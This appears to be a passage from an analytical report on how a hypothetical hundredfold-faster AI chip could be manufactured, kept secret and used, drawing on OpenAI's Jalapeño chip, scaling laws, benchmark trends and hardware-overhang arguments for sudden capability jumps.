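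A chip with a new kind of component begins as a laboratory device. Researchers make a few components, measure them and join them into small circuits, which can take many years. The analog method of solving matrix equations, for example, took seven years to go from a published experiment to Anatrix's commercial chip. OpenAI could skip this step because its Jalapeño chip uses ordinary transistors. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), makes Jalapeño. It produces about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Taiwan News.

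Next, engineers design the circuits, lay out the transistors and wires, and test the design in simulation. This usually takes two to three years for an advanced chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June, it said the chip took only nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends its finished design to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The shorter figure probably leaves out some early work, because it would put the start of design in February 2025, when Reuters was already reporting that OpenAI would finalize a design within a few months.

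The factory then builds the chip layer by layer on a wafer. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes roughly six months to produce a finished chip, unless the customer pays much more for faster work (Republic World (2025), carrying the Reuters report). If the first chips don't work, the engineers have to find the fault and usually tape out again. Jalapeño's first chips worked. They seem to have arrived in about May 2026, since Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had spent three months testing physical chips. By then the factory was making a revised version that should do about 25 percent more work per watt.

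Even a good design produces some bad chips, because every wafer has defects. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the yield (the share of chips without a defect) is

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area. An H100 covers 8.1 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 44 percent of chips that size would be perfect. With 0.5, which is a plausible figure for an immature process, fewer than 2 percent would be. (Both densities are for illustration.) Designers can rescue many of the others by including spare circuits, as OpenAI did.

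The good chips then go to packaging, where each Jalapeño gets six stacks of high-bandwidth memory that together hold 216 gibibytes and supply 15.4 terabytes per second, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. The finished packages also need testing, which takes longer with each generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

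A chip with a new design also needs new software. Programmers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out each part of a model's arithmetic, and some of Jalapeño's are about 3,000 lines long. Each new family of models needs more kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how the team used AI to get three models that were not in its original plan running well within two months.

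Finally, the chips go into racks. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips, a second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that manage them, and the pair draws about 160 kilowatts. OpenAI planned to install the first systems, in limited numbers, by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. The end of 2027 would be about a year and a half after the first working chip and three and a half years after the project began.

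### What Jalapeño's benchmarks measured

In August 2026 OpenAI published results from testing Jalapeño on three openly available models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and it completed requests in 28 to 59 percent of the time they took. The energy efficiency of leading machines has usually improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, so the gain per kilowatt equals about one and a half to two years of ordinary progress.

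Those figures divide the work by each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. The GB300 was still faster per chip package. TechRadar puts its lead at 20 to 25 percent, and multiplying OpenAI's published results by the power ratings gives 20 percent on one model and 30 percent on another.

The same results also include a hundredfold gain. On the DeepSeek R1 model, the Nvidia system could send text to a user at no more than about 169 tokens per second. At that speed, Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt, because the Nvidia system could reach it only by serving about one user at a time, while Jalapeño could serve many. When both chips ran at their most efficient settings, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per kilowatt. A company could have used the larger figure to announce a hundredfold improvement over Nvidia without lying.

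OpenAI produced all the results itself. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run their full set, and they note that the tests used single requests, which are easier to handle than the long tasks of AI agents. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin generation a fairer comparison. By their comparison with early Rubin results, Jalapeño produces more text per megawatt and about the same per dollar. OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Rubin, and the chip can't train models, as TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out.

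### What is in short supply

A company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips has to compete for factory space, packaging, memory and electricity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity on its two most advanced manufacturing processes and in CoWoS, its method of packaging processors with memory. Nvidia and Apple take most of the available capacity. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC reportedly aims to raise CoWoS capacity from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, but some of the equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive.

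The memory shortage may last longer. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix, expects it to continue until the end of 2030 (东方财富网, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). Long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The chairman of its parent group estimates that the supply of memory wafers is more than 20 percent below demand and that securing more will take four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*).

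These forecasts come from memory sellers, who benefit when customers expect higher prices. The shortage could also end early if AI companies spend less. Ganglani notes that fear of such a slowdown had helped halve SK Hynix's share price since the middle of the year. But TrendForce, a market research firm, also expects high-bandwidth memory to cost 121 percent more in 2027 than in 2026, according to *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026).

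Shan and colleagues write that data-center power constrains OpenAI more than money or floor space does, which is why it designed its Jalapeño chip for efficiency. Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it, so some operators install gas turbines next to their data centers. On 1 December 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was negotiating to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips at one site. At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, that would be up to 240,000 chips.

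### Two thousand chips

A large enough leap in performance would get around most of these shortages, because the company would need far fewer chips. In 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000 accelerators. If a new chip really did the work of 100 of them, 2,000 would match the whole cluster. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the order would come to

2,000 / 60 ≈ 34 wafers

before losses. With a yield of 44 percent it would be about 75. Factories commonly move wafers in boxes of 25, so this is two or three boxes.

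Packaging would hardly be an obstacle either. The research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, and puts demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging at 2.165 million wafers (聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). At about ten accelerators per wafer, two thousand accelerators would need about 200 wafers, which is less than an hour's work at the expected rate. If each accelerator had six stacks of memory, the order would be 12,000 stacks, a tiny amount even in a shortage.

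The chips would also need little power if each drew no more than a Jalapeño does. OpenAI can already connect 2,048 Jalapeños in one network of 16 racks, each with a companion rack. That network draws about 2.6 megawatts, while Colossus needed about 300 megawatts.

Matching Colossus would not be decisive by itself, because its successor has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Ten times the successor's computing power would require 150,000 chips that each did the work of 100 H100s. Making them would take 2,500 wafers before losses, and running them would take about 190 megawatts. Existing factories and data centers could handle that, although other customers would have to wait.

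### Why the order might not be so small

The calculation assumes that each chip can do all the work of 100 Jalapeños, which would require 1,540 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. With today's memory, that takes 600 stacks, and Jalapeño has room for six. Buying the stacks might be possible, since 2,000 such chips would need 1.2 million of them, less than 1 percent of what 26 million accelerators with six stacks each would use. But nobody has a way to fit 600 stacks around one processor. The chip would need a much faster kind of memory, which no factory makes in volume.

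A designer can reduce the need for outside memory by keeping more data on the chip. But if the outside memory gets no faster, arithmetic that is a hundred times faster needs square matrices with a hundred times as many rows, as in the earlier example, and each matrix takes up ten thousand times as much space. At one byte per number, three matrices of 300 rows fit in 270 kilobytes, but three of 30,000 rows need 2.7 gigabytes.

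The gain would be smaller if memory and connections did not keep up. In the earlier example of a training run that spends 10 percent of its time on communication, arithmetic a hundred times faster makes the run only about nine times faster. The company would then need about 22,000 chips to match Colossus, or about 360 wafers before losses, which is still a small order for TSMC. The shortages would become a serious obstacle again only if the real gain were close to the ordinary one.

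Software would delay an unusual chip more than a conventional one. OpenAI's programmers could start work before the Jalapeño chips arrived because they had a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent. But Jalapeño does the same kind of digital arithmetic as other accelerators. An analog chip makes small errors in every multiplication, so its owner might have to change the models or the training method as well as the kernels. A simulator also may not predict all the errors of a new device.

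A new manufacturing process may cause the longest delay. TSMC plans to start trial production on its next major process, A14, in 2027 and mass production in 2028 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026)). A14 is a conventional improvement that should reduce power by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed. A process with new materials would probably take longer, and its early yield might be very low. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, each wafer would have about one perfect chip, so the company would need about 2,000 wafers for a small cluster. A trial line might make those within months, so a small cluster might be possible without a mass-production line.

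### How short the interval could be

The table gives rough estimates of the time from the first working chip to a cluster equivalent to 200,000 ordinary accelerators. The estimates don't include the training run, which often takes weeks or longer.

| Assumption | Chips needed | Time to a full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain, as with Jalapeño | 100,000 to 200,000 | about 18 months |
| Hundredfold gain with existing process and memory, all wafers ordered at tape-out | 2,000 | about 3 months |
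| The same, but main order placed after three months of tests | 2,000 | about 9 months |
| Hundredfold gain that needs a new manufacturing process | 2,000 | a year or more |
| Hundredfold gain that needs a new kind of memory | 2,000 | two years or more |

The three-month case requires a company to order all its wafers before it knows whether the chip works. A rich company could afford to risk the price of 34 to 75 wafers. It would also have to buy the memory and build the racks in advance, and skip much of the testing that OpenAI was still doing three months after its first chips arrived. If the first version had a serious fault, a new tape-out would add about six months.

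The estimate for a new process is based on TSMC's plan for A14. For new memory, a useful comparison is SK Hynix's packaging and testing plant in Cheongju, South Korea, although it will handle an existing kind of memory. Construction was due to run from April 2026 to the end of 2027.

The designs with short intervals are also the least likely to bring a hundredfold gain. A designer who uses an existing manufacturing process gets the same transistors as everyone else, so the gain has to come from arranging circuits and memory better. OpenAI designed Jalapeño from scratch for language models and improved peak efficiency by less than a factor of two. A new device might do far better, but it would probably need a new process, new memory or both. EUCLYD promises a hundredfold gain with digital chips, but it plans full production only from 2028.

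### Could a company keep it secret?

At almost every step, a chip company has to share information with outsiders:

| Step | Outsiders involved | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory device | Research partners, suppliers of materials | That the device works, and roughly how well |
| Design | A partner such as Broadcom | The architecture and expected speed |
| Manufacture | The foundry | The complete layout and the size of the order |
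| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron | The bandwidth and capacity of each chip |
| Packaging and testing | The foundry or a packaging company | How many working chips there are |
| Installation | Server makers, landlords, lenders, power companies | The size and date of the cluster |

Jalapeño did not stay secret for long. According to Data Center Dynamics, rumors that OpenAI might make its own chips began in late 2023, before the design work started, and reports of talks with chip designers followed in July 2024. That October, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) named both partners, about 20 months before the official announcement. In November 2026, reporters also covered meetings between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Samsung, SK Group, TSMC and several server makers.

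The early reports covered partners, factories and schedules. The chip's measured performance seems to have become public only when OpenAI and Broadcom chose to discuss it. A company with a God chip might therefore be able to hide how good the chip was, even if it couldn't hide the project. Suppliers sign confidentiality agreements, and a foundry that makes chips for many customers might see nothing unusual in an order for 75 wafers. The foundry would know the chip's layout, but not necessarily how fast it ran a large model.

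It therefore seems possible to keep the chip secret for three to nine months if it uses existing processes and memory. A new process or a new kind of memory would involve more suppliers for longer, and specialists would probably know about the device years before the first cluster was built, even if they underestimated it. People who track AI progress by looking for large construction sites and power plants would miss a cluster of 2,000 chips, because it could run on 2.6 megawatts inside an existing data center.

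## What extra computing power buys in capability

Training is the only use of a faster chip that changes the model, while the others get more out of an existing model.

### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, giving every possible token a probability. Developers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

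Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar, because nobody can reliably predict the last line of a proof without following the argument. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the field's other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training this kind of predictor.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found a power law,

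L = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. With a hundred times the compute, the loss is multiplied by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, so it falls by about 21 percent. Rules of this kind, called scaling laws, let developers forecast the loss of an expensive training run from a series of cheap ones.

According to this formula, enough compute would bring the loss to zero. That can't be right, because a writer often has several good words to choose from, and no predictor can know which one comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

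L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which the researchers estimated at 1.69 for their text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outperformed a model four times its size that had used about as much compute.

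For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is above the floor. With a hundred times the compute, a developer could make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text, which would bring the loss to 1.81. That would cut the total loss by only 6 percent but halve the part above the floor.

This requires ten times as much text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text by human writers at about 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion, so ten times as much would exceed the estimate. If Chinchilla's developers had found no more text and put all the extra compute into a model a hundred times larger, the loss would have fallen only to 1.87, about half the improvement from making both the model and the text ten times larger. Developers can stretch their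 data by training on the same text several times or by having existing models write more. Writing text takes compute, so a God chip would help with that too.

### What a lower loss has meant in practice

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's own models, which the company measures on code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared at each level:

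| Loss | Model | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but Pachocki expects more major advances |

Between 0.99 and 0.76, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises from 37 to 47 percent. That looks like a modest change, but it separates the original ChatGPT from a system that solves problems on which mathematicians had been stuck. Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. So a scaling law can forecast the loss of a model trained on God chips, but not what that model could do. (Researchers also disagree about whether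 such abilities really appear abruptly.)

A hundredfold increase in compute could plausibly reach the next level in the table. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code. If the floor were 0.60, and a hundredfold increase again halved the part above it, a model at 0.76 would fall to 0.68. If the floor were 0.70, the model would fall only to 0.73. Training compute has recently grown a hundredfold about every three years anyway, so the chip would make this model possible up to three years earlier.

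But loss is an incomplete measure of ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly because of reasoning and better post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate.

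In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models progress without a lower loss. He compared reasoning models that had the same loss but different release dates, using only models whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts he can assume, about half of recent progress came from something other than better prediction. But some of that half also took compute. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever worked, so a faster chip would allow more attempts.

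### More computation for each answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that thinks ten times as long uses roughly ten times the compute. Thinking longer doesn't change the model's loss, but Pachocki says it drastically increases the model's capabilities.

A developer can also have the model make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

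1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63 percent. If each has a one in a million chance, a hundred attempts raise it to only 0.01 percent. Someone or something also has to identify the successful attempt. A computer can do this for a formal proof or a program that comes with tests, but nobody can quickly check a hundred business plans.

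In measurements from 2025 and 2026, models' scores rose only slowly with the amount of thinking. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, which meant two more problems solved.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 percent, and each tenfold increase added about the same amount. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would improve results by up to 118 percent, slightly more than doubling them. Newer models made a much bigger difference than this. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024)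 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, nearly six times as many.

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models, which spend more compute on each answer. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, are only slightly higher in a table published by Epoch AI:

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
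| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.8 | 154.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.2 | 157.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.6 | 161.3 | 2.7 |

The best score on this index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the Pro versions are one to two months ahead of the ordinary ones. The ordinary versions already used a very high reasoning setting, so extra thinking could add less. The gain grew with each model, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than any of the gains.

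### The same mind, faster

A chip running a hundred times faster than usual would finish a month of uninterrupted machine work in about seven hours (720 hours / 100 = 7.2 hours), assuming its memory is also a hundred times faster.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He imagined a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but the thesis would be one a person could have written.

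Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. Similarly, running a model on a faster chip won't solve a problem if the model can't form the idea the problem needs.

The distinction between speed and intelligence is less sharp for a mind that can already make progress. Human beings have not become much more intelligent since antiquity, but over two thousand years they worked out calculus, quantum mechanics and the computer. A mind that could do the work of centuries in a few years would seem brilliant, even if each of its thoughts was ordinary. So the value of speed depends on whether a model can keep building on its own results, and current models may be weak at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems seem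 to struggle to learn from experience.

Amdahl's law applies here too, because experiments and people don't speed up with the chip. If a biology project takes 20 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for cells to grow, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about three times faster. In AI research, many experiments are themselves computations, so the new chip would shorten them too, if there were enough chips to run both the researchers' models and their experiments. A manager's approval or a customer's reply would still take as long as before.

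Better models can also save time on existing hardware. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### The first models on a new chip would be old ones

The first use of a God chip would be to run existing models, which would be ready as soon as programmers had adapted them to the new hardware. Training a new model would take longer, because a large training run takes weeks or months and the developer then has to post-train and test the model.

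AI progress already regularly makes existing abilities cheaper to use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performs about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That is nearly a sevenfold saving in under three months, and three such savings in a row would exceed a hundredfold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an estimate that, at the upper bound, nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. With a hundred times the computing power, a shortage of useful work would probably limit the number of agents before a shortage of chips did.

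A company might also have a model too large to offer to all its users. In online comments on AI hardware, Nesov argues that new server systems determine the size of the flagship model a company can serve. He expected Nvidia's NVL576 system, announced for 2027, to be widely installed only in 2029, and thought it would let companies like OpenAI offer the next size of model. A God chip could remove that limit at once. The public would then see a sudden improvement, although the model might have existed inside the company for some time.

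Superintelligence could arrive on the day the chips are switched on only if an existing model could become superintelligent by running faster or in more copies. Otherwise the chips' owner would first have to train a new model, which takes at least several weeks and is hard to do without noticing.

### Has general ability ever jumped?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public record of how smoothly AI has improved. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and the speedup began around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

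Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the largest gain from one record-setting model to the next was about 6 points, when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. That is about five months of progress at 15 points a year, or about nine months at the slower rate from before April 2024. Both are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires to count a gain as a jump. The advance came from training a model to reason at length and needed no new kind of chip.

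A more recent step was almost as large. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At 15 points a year, a five-point gain would take four months. Fable 5.2 came about two months after Astra, so it was roughly two months early. Bogaart and her coauthors call the jump notable and above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is a single data point. On Artificial Analysis' separate index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and placed second, behind Fable 5.2.

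A God chip could produce a much larger step. Training compute has recently grown a hundredfold every 2.9 years, and the index rises by about 43 points in that time. Better methods caused some of that rise, so the chip alone would add less. If compute accounted for half, a model trained on God chips would score about 22 points more than its predecessor, nearly four times the step to o1.

Nobody has yet observed what happens when compute suddenly increases a hundredfold. The index rose steadily while developers were also adding compute steadily, so its smoothness, though good evidence about ordinary progress, is weak evidence about what a God chip would do.

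### Why a single test can leap

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September, less than six months after the release.

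Steady progress can produce such a leap because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. It treats a model's score on a test as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise. Take an imaginary test with a difficulty of 165 and a steepness of 0.5:

| Capability of the model | Score on the test |
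|---|---|
| 155 | 0.7% |
| 160 | 8% |
| 165 | 50% |
| 170 | 92% |

Each row is 5 points above the last, which equals four months of ordinary progress. Someone who followed only this test would see almost nothing happen for years, then a breakthrough, then almost nothing again. A broad index rises smoothly because it averages tests of many difficulties, whose scores jump at different times.

The curve is steeper for long tasks. If a puzzle takes 20 correct moves in a row and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it solves the puzzle 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per move, it solves the puzzle 82 percent of the time.

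The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard setup. ARC Prize measured both scores on the same day, but for the higher one it used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. This change in software added 37 percentage points with the same model and chip.

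### What a broad index may hide

An average score can hide a leap in one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. If a model suddenly became superhuman at AI research but stayed the same at everything else, its overall score might hardly move, even though that leap would matter most for an intelligence explosion.

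The scores are also less exact than they look. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 161, with an interval from 158 to 169, which is wider than any step from one record model to the next. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 in later figures, after Epoch AI changed its statistical method, though Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average. The order of the models can be more certain than their scores. Under the new method, Astra has a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

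Perfect scores are a problem because the formula above gives 100 percent only at infinite capability, so a statistician has to replace them with slightly lower ones. On the imaginary test, replacing 100 percent with 99 percent implies a capability of about 174, while 99.9 percent implies about 179. The index combines many tests, which reduces the effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement still affects the index. As models reach the top of more tests, a real leap would become harder to measure.

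The most important omission from public indexes may be unreleased models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, discusses an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for an internal model, Model 4, while Fable 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A company that trained a model on God chips could likewise use it internally for months before it appeared in any public index.

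## Why some forecasters expect a sudden jump

AI's general ability has risen fairly smoothly so far, but some forecasters still expect a sudden jump. The best-known arguments for one start from the idea that the world already has enough computing power for superintelligence, or soon will, and that the missing piece is a technical insight rather than a better chip.

### Hardware overhang

A sudden jump could come from a hardware overhang, in which abundant hardware is in place before anyone knows the algorithm that would turn it into a superintelligence. Companies buy more and better chips every year for the AI they already have, so the unused potential grows. If somebody then found the algorithm, they could run it on a large scale immediately, and the first working version would already be strong.

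The overhang could be very large. By estimates Hutter collected, a human brain performs between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the first twenty years of life. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could do that much arithmetic in 7 to 70 minutes. Real training would take longer, because many learning steps must happen in sequence. But if someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, the largest data centers would have far more computing power than it needed.

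*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) calls a similar case "no runway". In this scenario, AI improves at about its current rate, with no clear plan for reaching human-level AI, until a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, lets researchers combine existing technology in a new way. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could not have sped this up, because there was no large engineering task to fund before the discovery.

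In this scenario, a God chip would add to the overhang. If the chip arrived before the discovery, the first version of the new algorithm could use a hundred times more compute. The chip would also let more people try to build a superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that if hardware were cheap enough, a small team could build one, and in the worst case so could anyone with a personal computer.

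The main objection is that a slightly worse algorithm would have used the same hardware a little earlier. Suppose the finished algorithm needs ten chips to match a person, the largest company has 100,000, and research doubles the efficiency of algorithms every year. A version 10,000 times less efficient could match a person by running on all the company's chips, and it would exist about 13 years before the finished one. The first human-level AI would therefore be slow and expensive, and the unused potential would never build up.

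This objection assumes that worse versions exist. But the insight might not work at all until somebody has the whole of it, much as a bomb needs a critical mass. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes I. J. Good suggesting this in 1959. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. Language models have not followed this pattern, since hundreds of millions of people found them useful while they were still much worse than experts at most things. Good could still be right about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

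### What could start a jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think AI is different. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons people have proposed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) AI Impacts found none of them convincing but considered the question open. It published the page by early 2018, before it finished its larger study of past jumps.

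One reason comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains are built in much the same way, but only humans have farms, cities and spacecraft. A small change in brain design seems to have had enormous effects, and AI researchers might come across a similar change in AI design.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build spacecraft, and that early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes by that standard. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they would probably build something a little worse than a human first. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets people share what they learn, than to individual intelligence.

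A related argument is that the human brain is mainly a larger version of the ape brain, so a modest increase in hardware can bring a large gain in ability. AI Impacts replied that if more hardware brought such gains, developers would already be using as much as they could get, and it saw no reason to expect a jump unless the opportunity to use more hardware appeared suddenly. A God chip would create such an opportunity, so this reply is weaker against a God chip than against ordinary progress.

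The argument that would best explain a jump is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. People could discover such an algorithm in very few steps, and if it were also very valuable, each step would bring a large gain. Human intelligence evolved fairly quickly, which suggests that the algorithm may not be complicated. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple, valuable things people have invented caused a jump.

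The one-algorithm argument has two versions. In the first, researchers have yet to find the algorithm, and the jump comes when they do. In the second, deep learning, the method behind current AI, already is the algorithm, and all that remains is to collect enough hardware. The God chip story depends on the second version. But hardware normally accumulates gradually, so even this version leads to a jump only if computing power increases suddenly.

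A jump could also come from a small improvement that crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat is the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts agrees that this can happen but expects people to spend more to reach a valuable threshold sooner. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second. Gunmakers would pay nearly a hundred times as much to build one, so bullet speed would jump, but usefulness per dollar would not. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this description, since explosive power jumped relative to weight but perhaps not relative to cost.

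This reply works only if people know where the threshold is. Gunmakers can measure the speed of a bullet, but OpenAI could not tell in advance at what loss each ability would appear. A developer who doesn't know that a threshold is near has no reason to pay extra to cross it.

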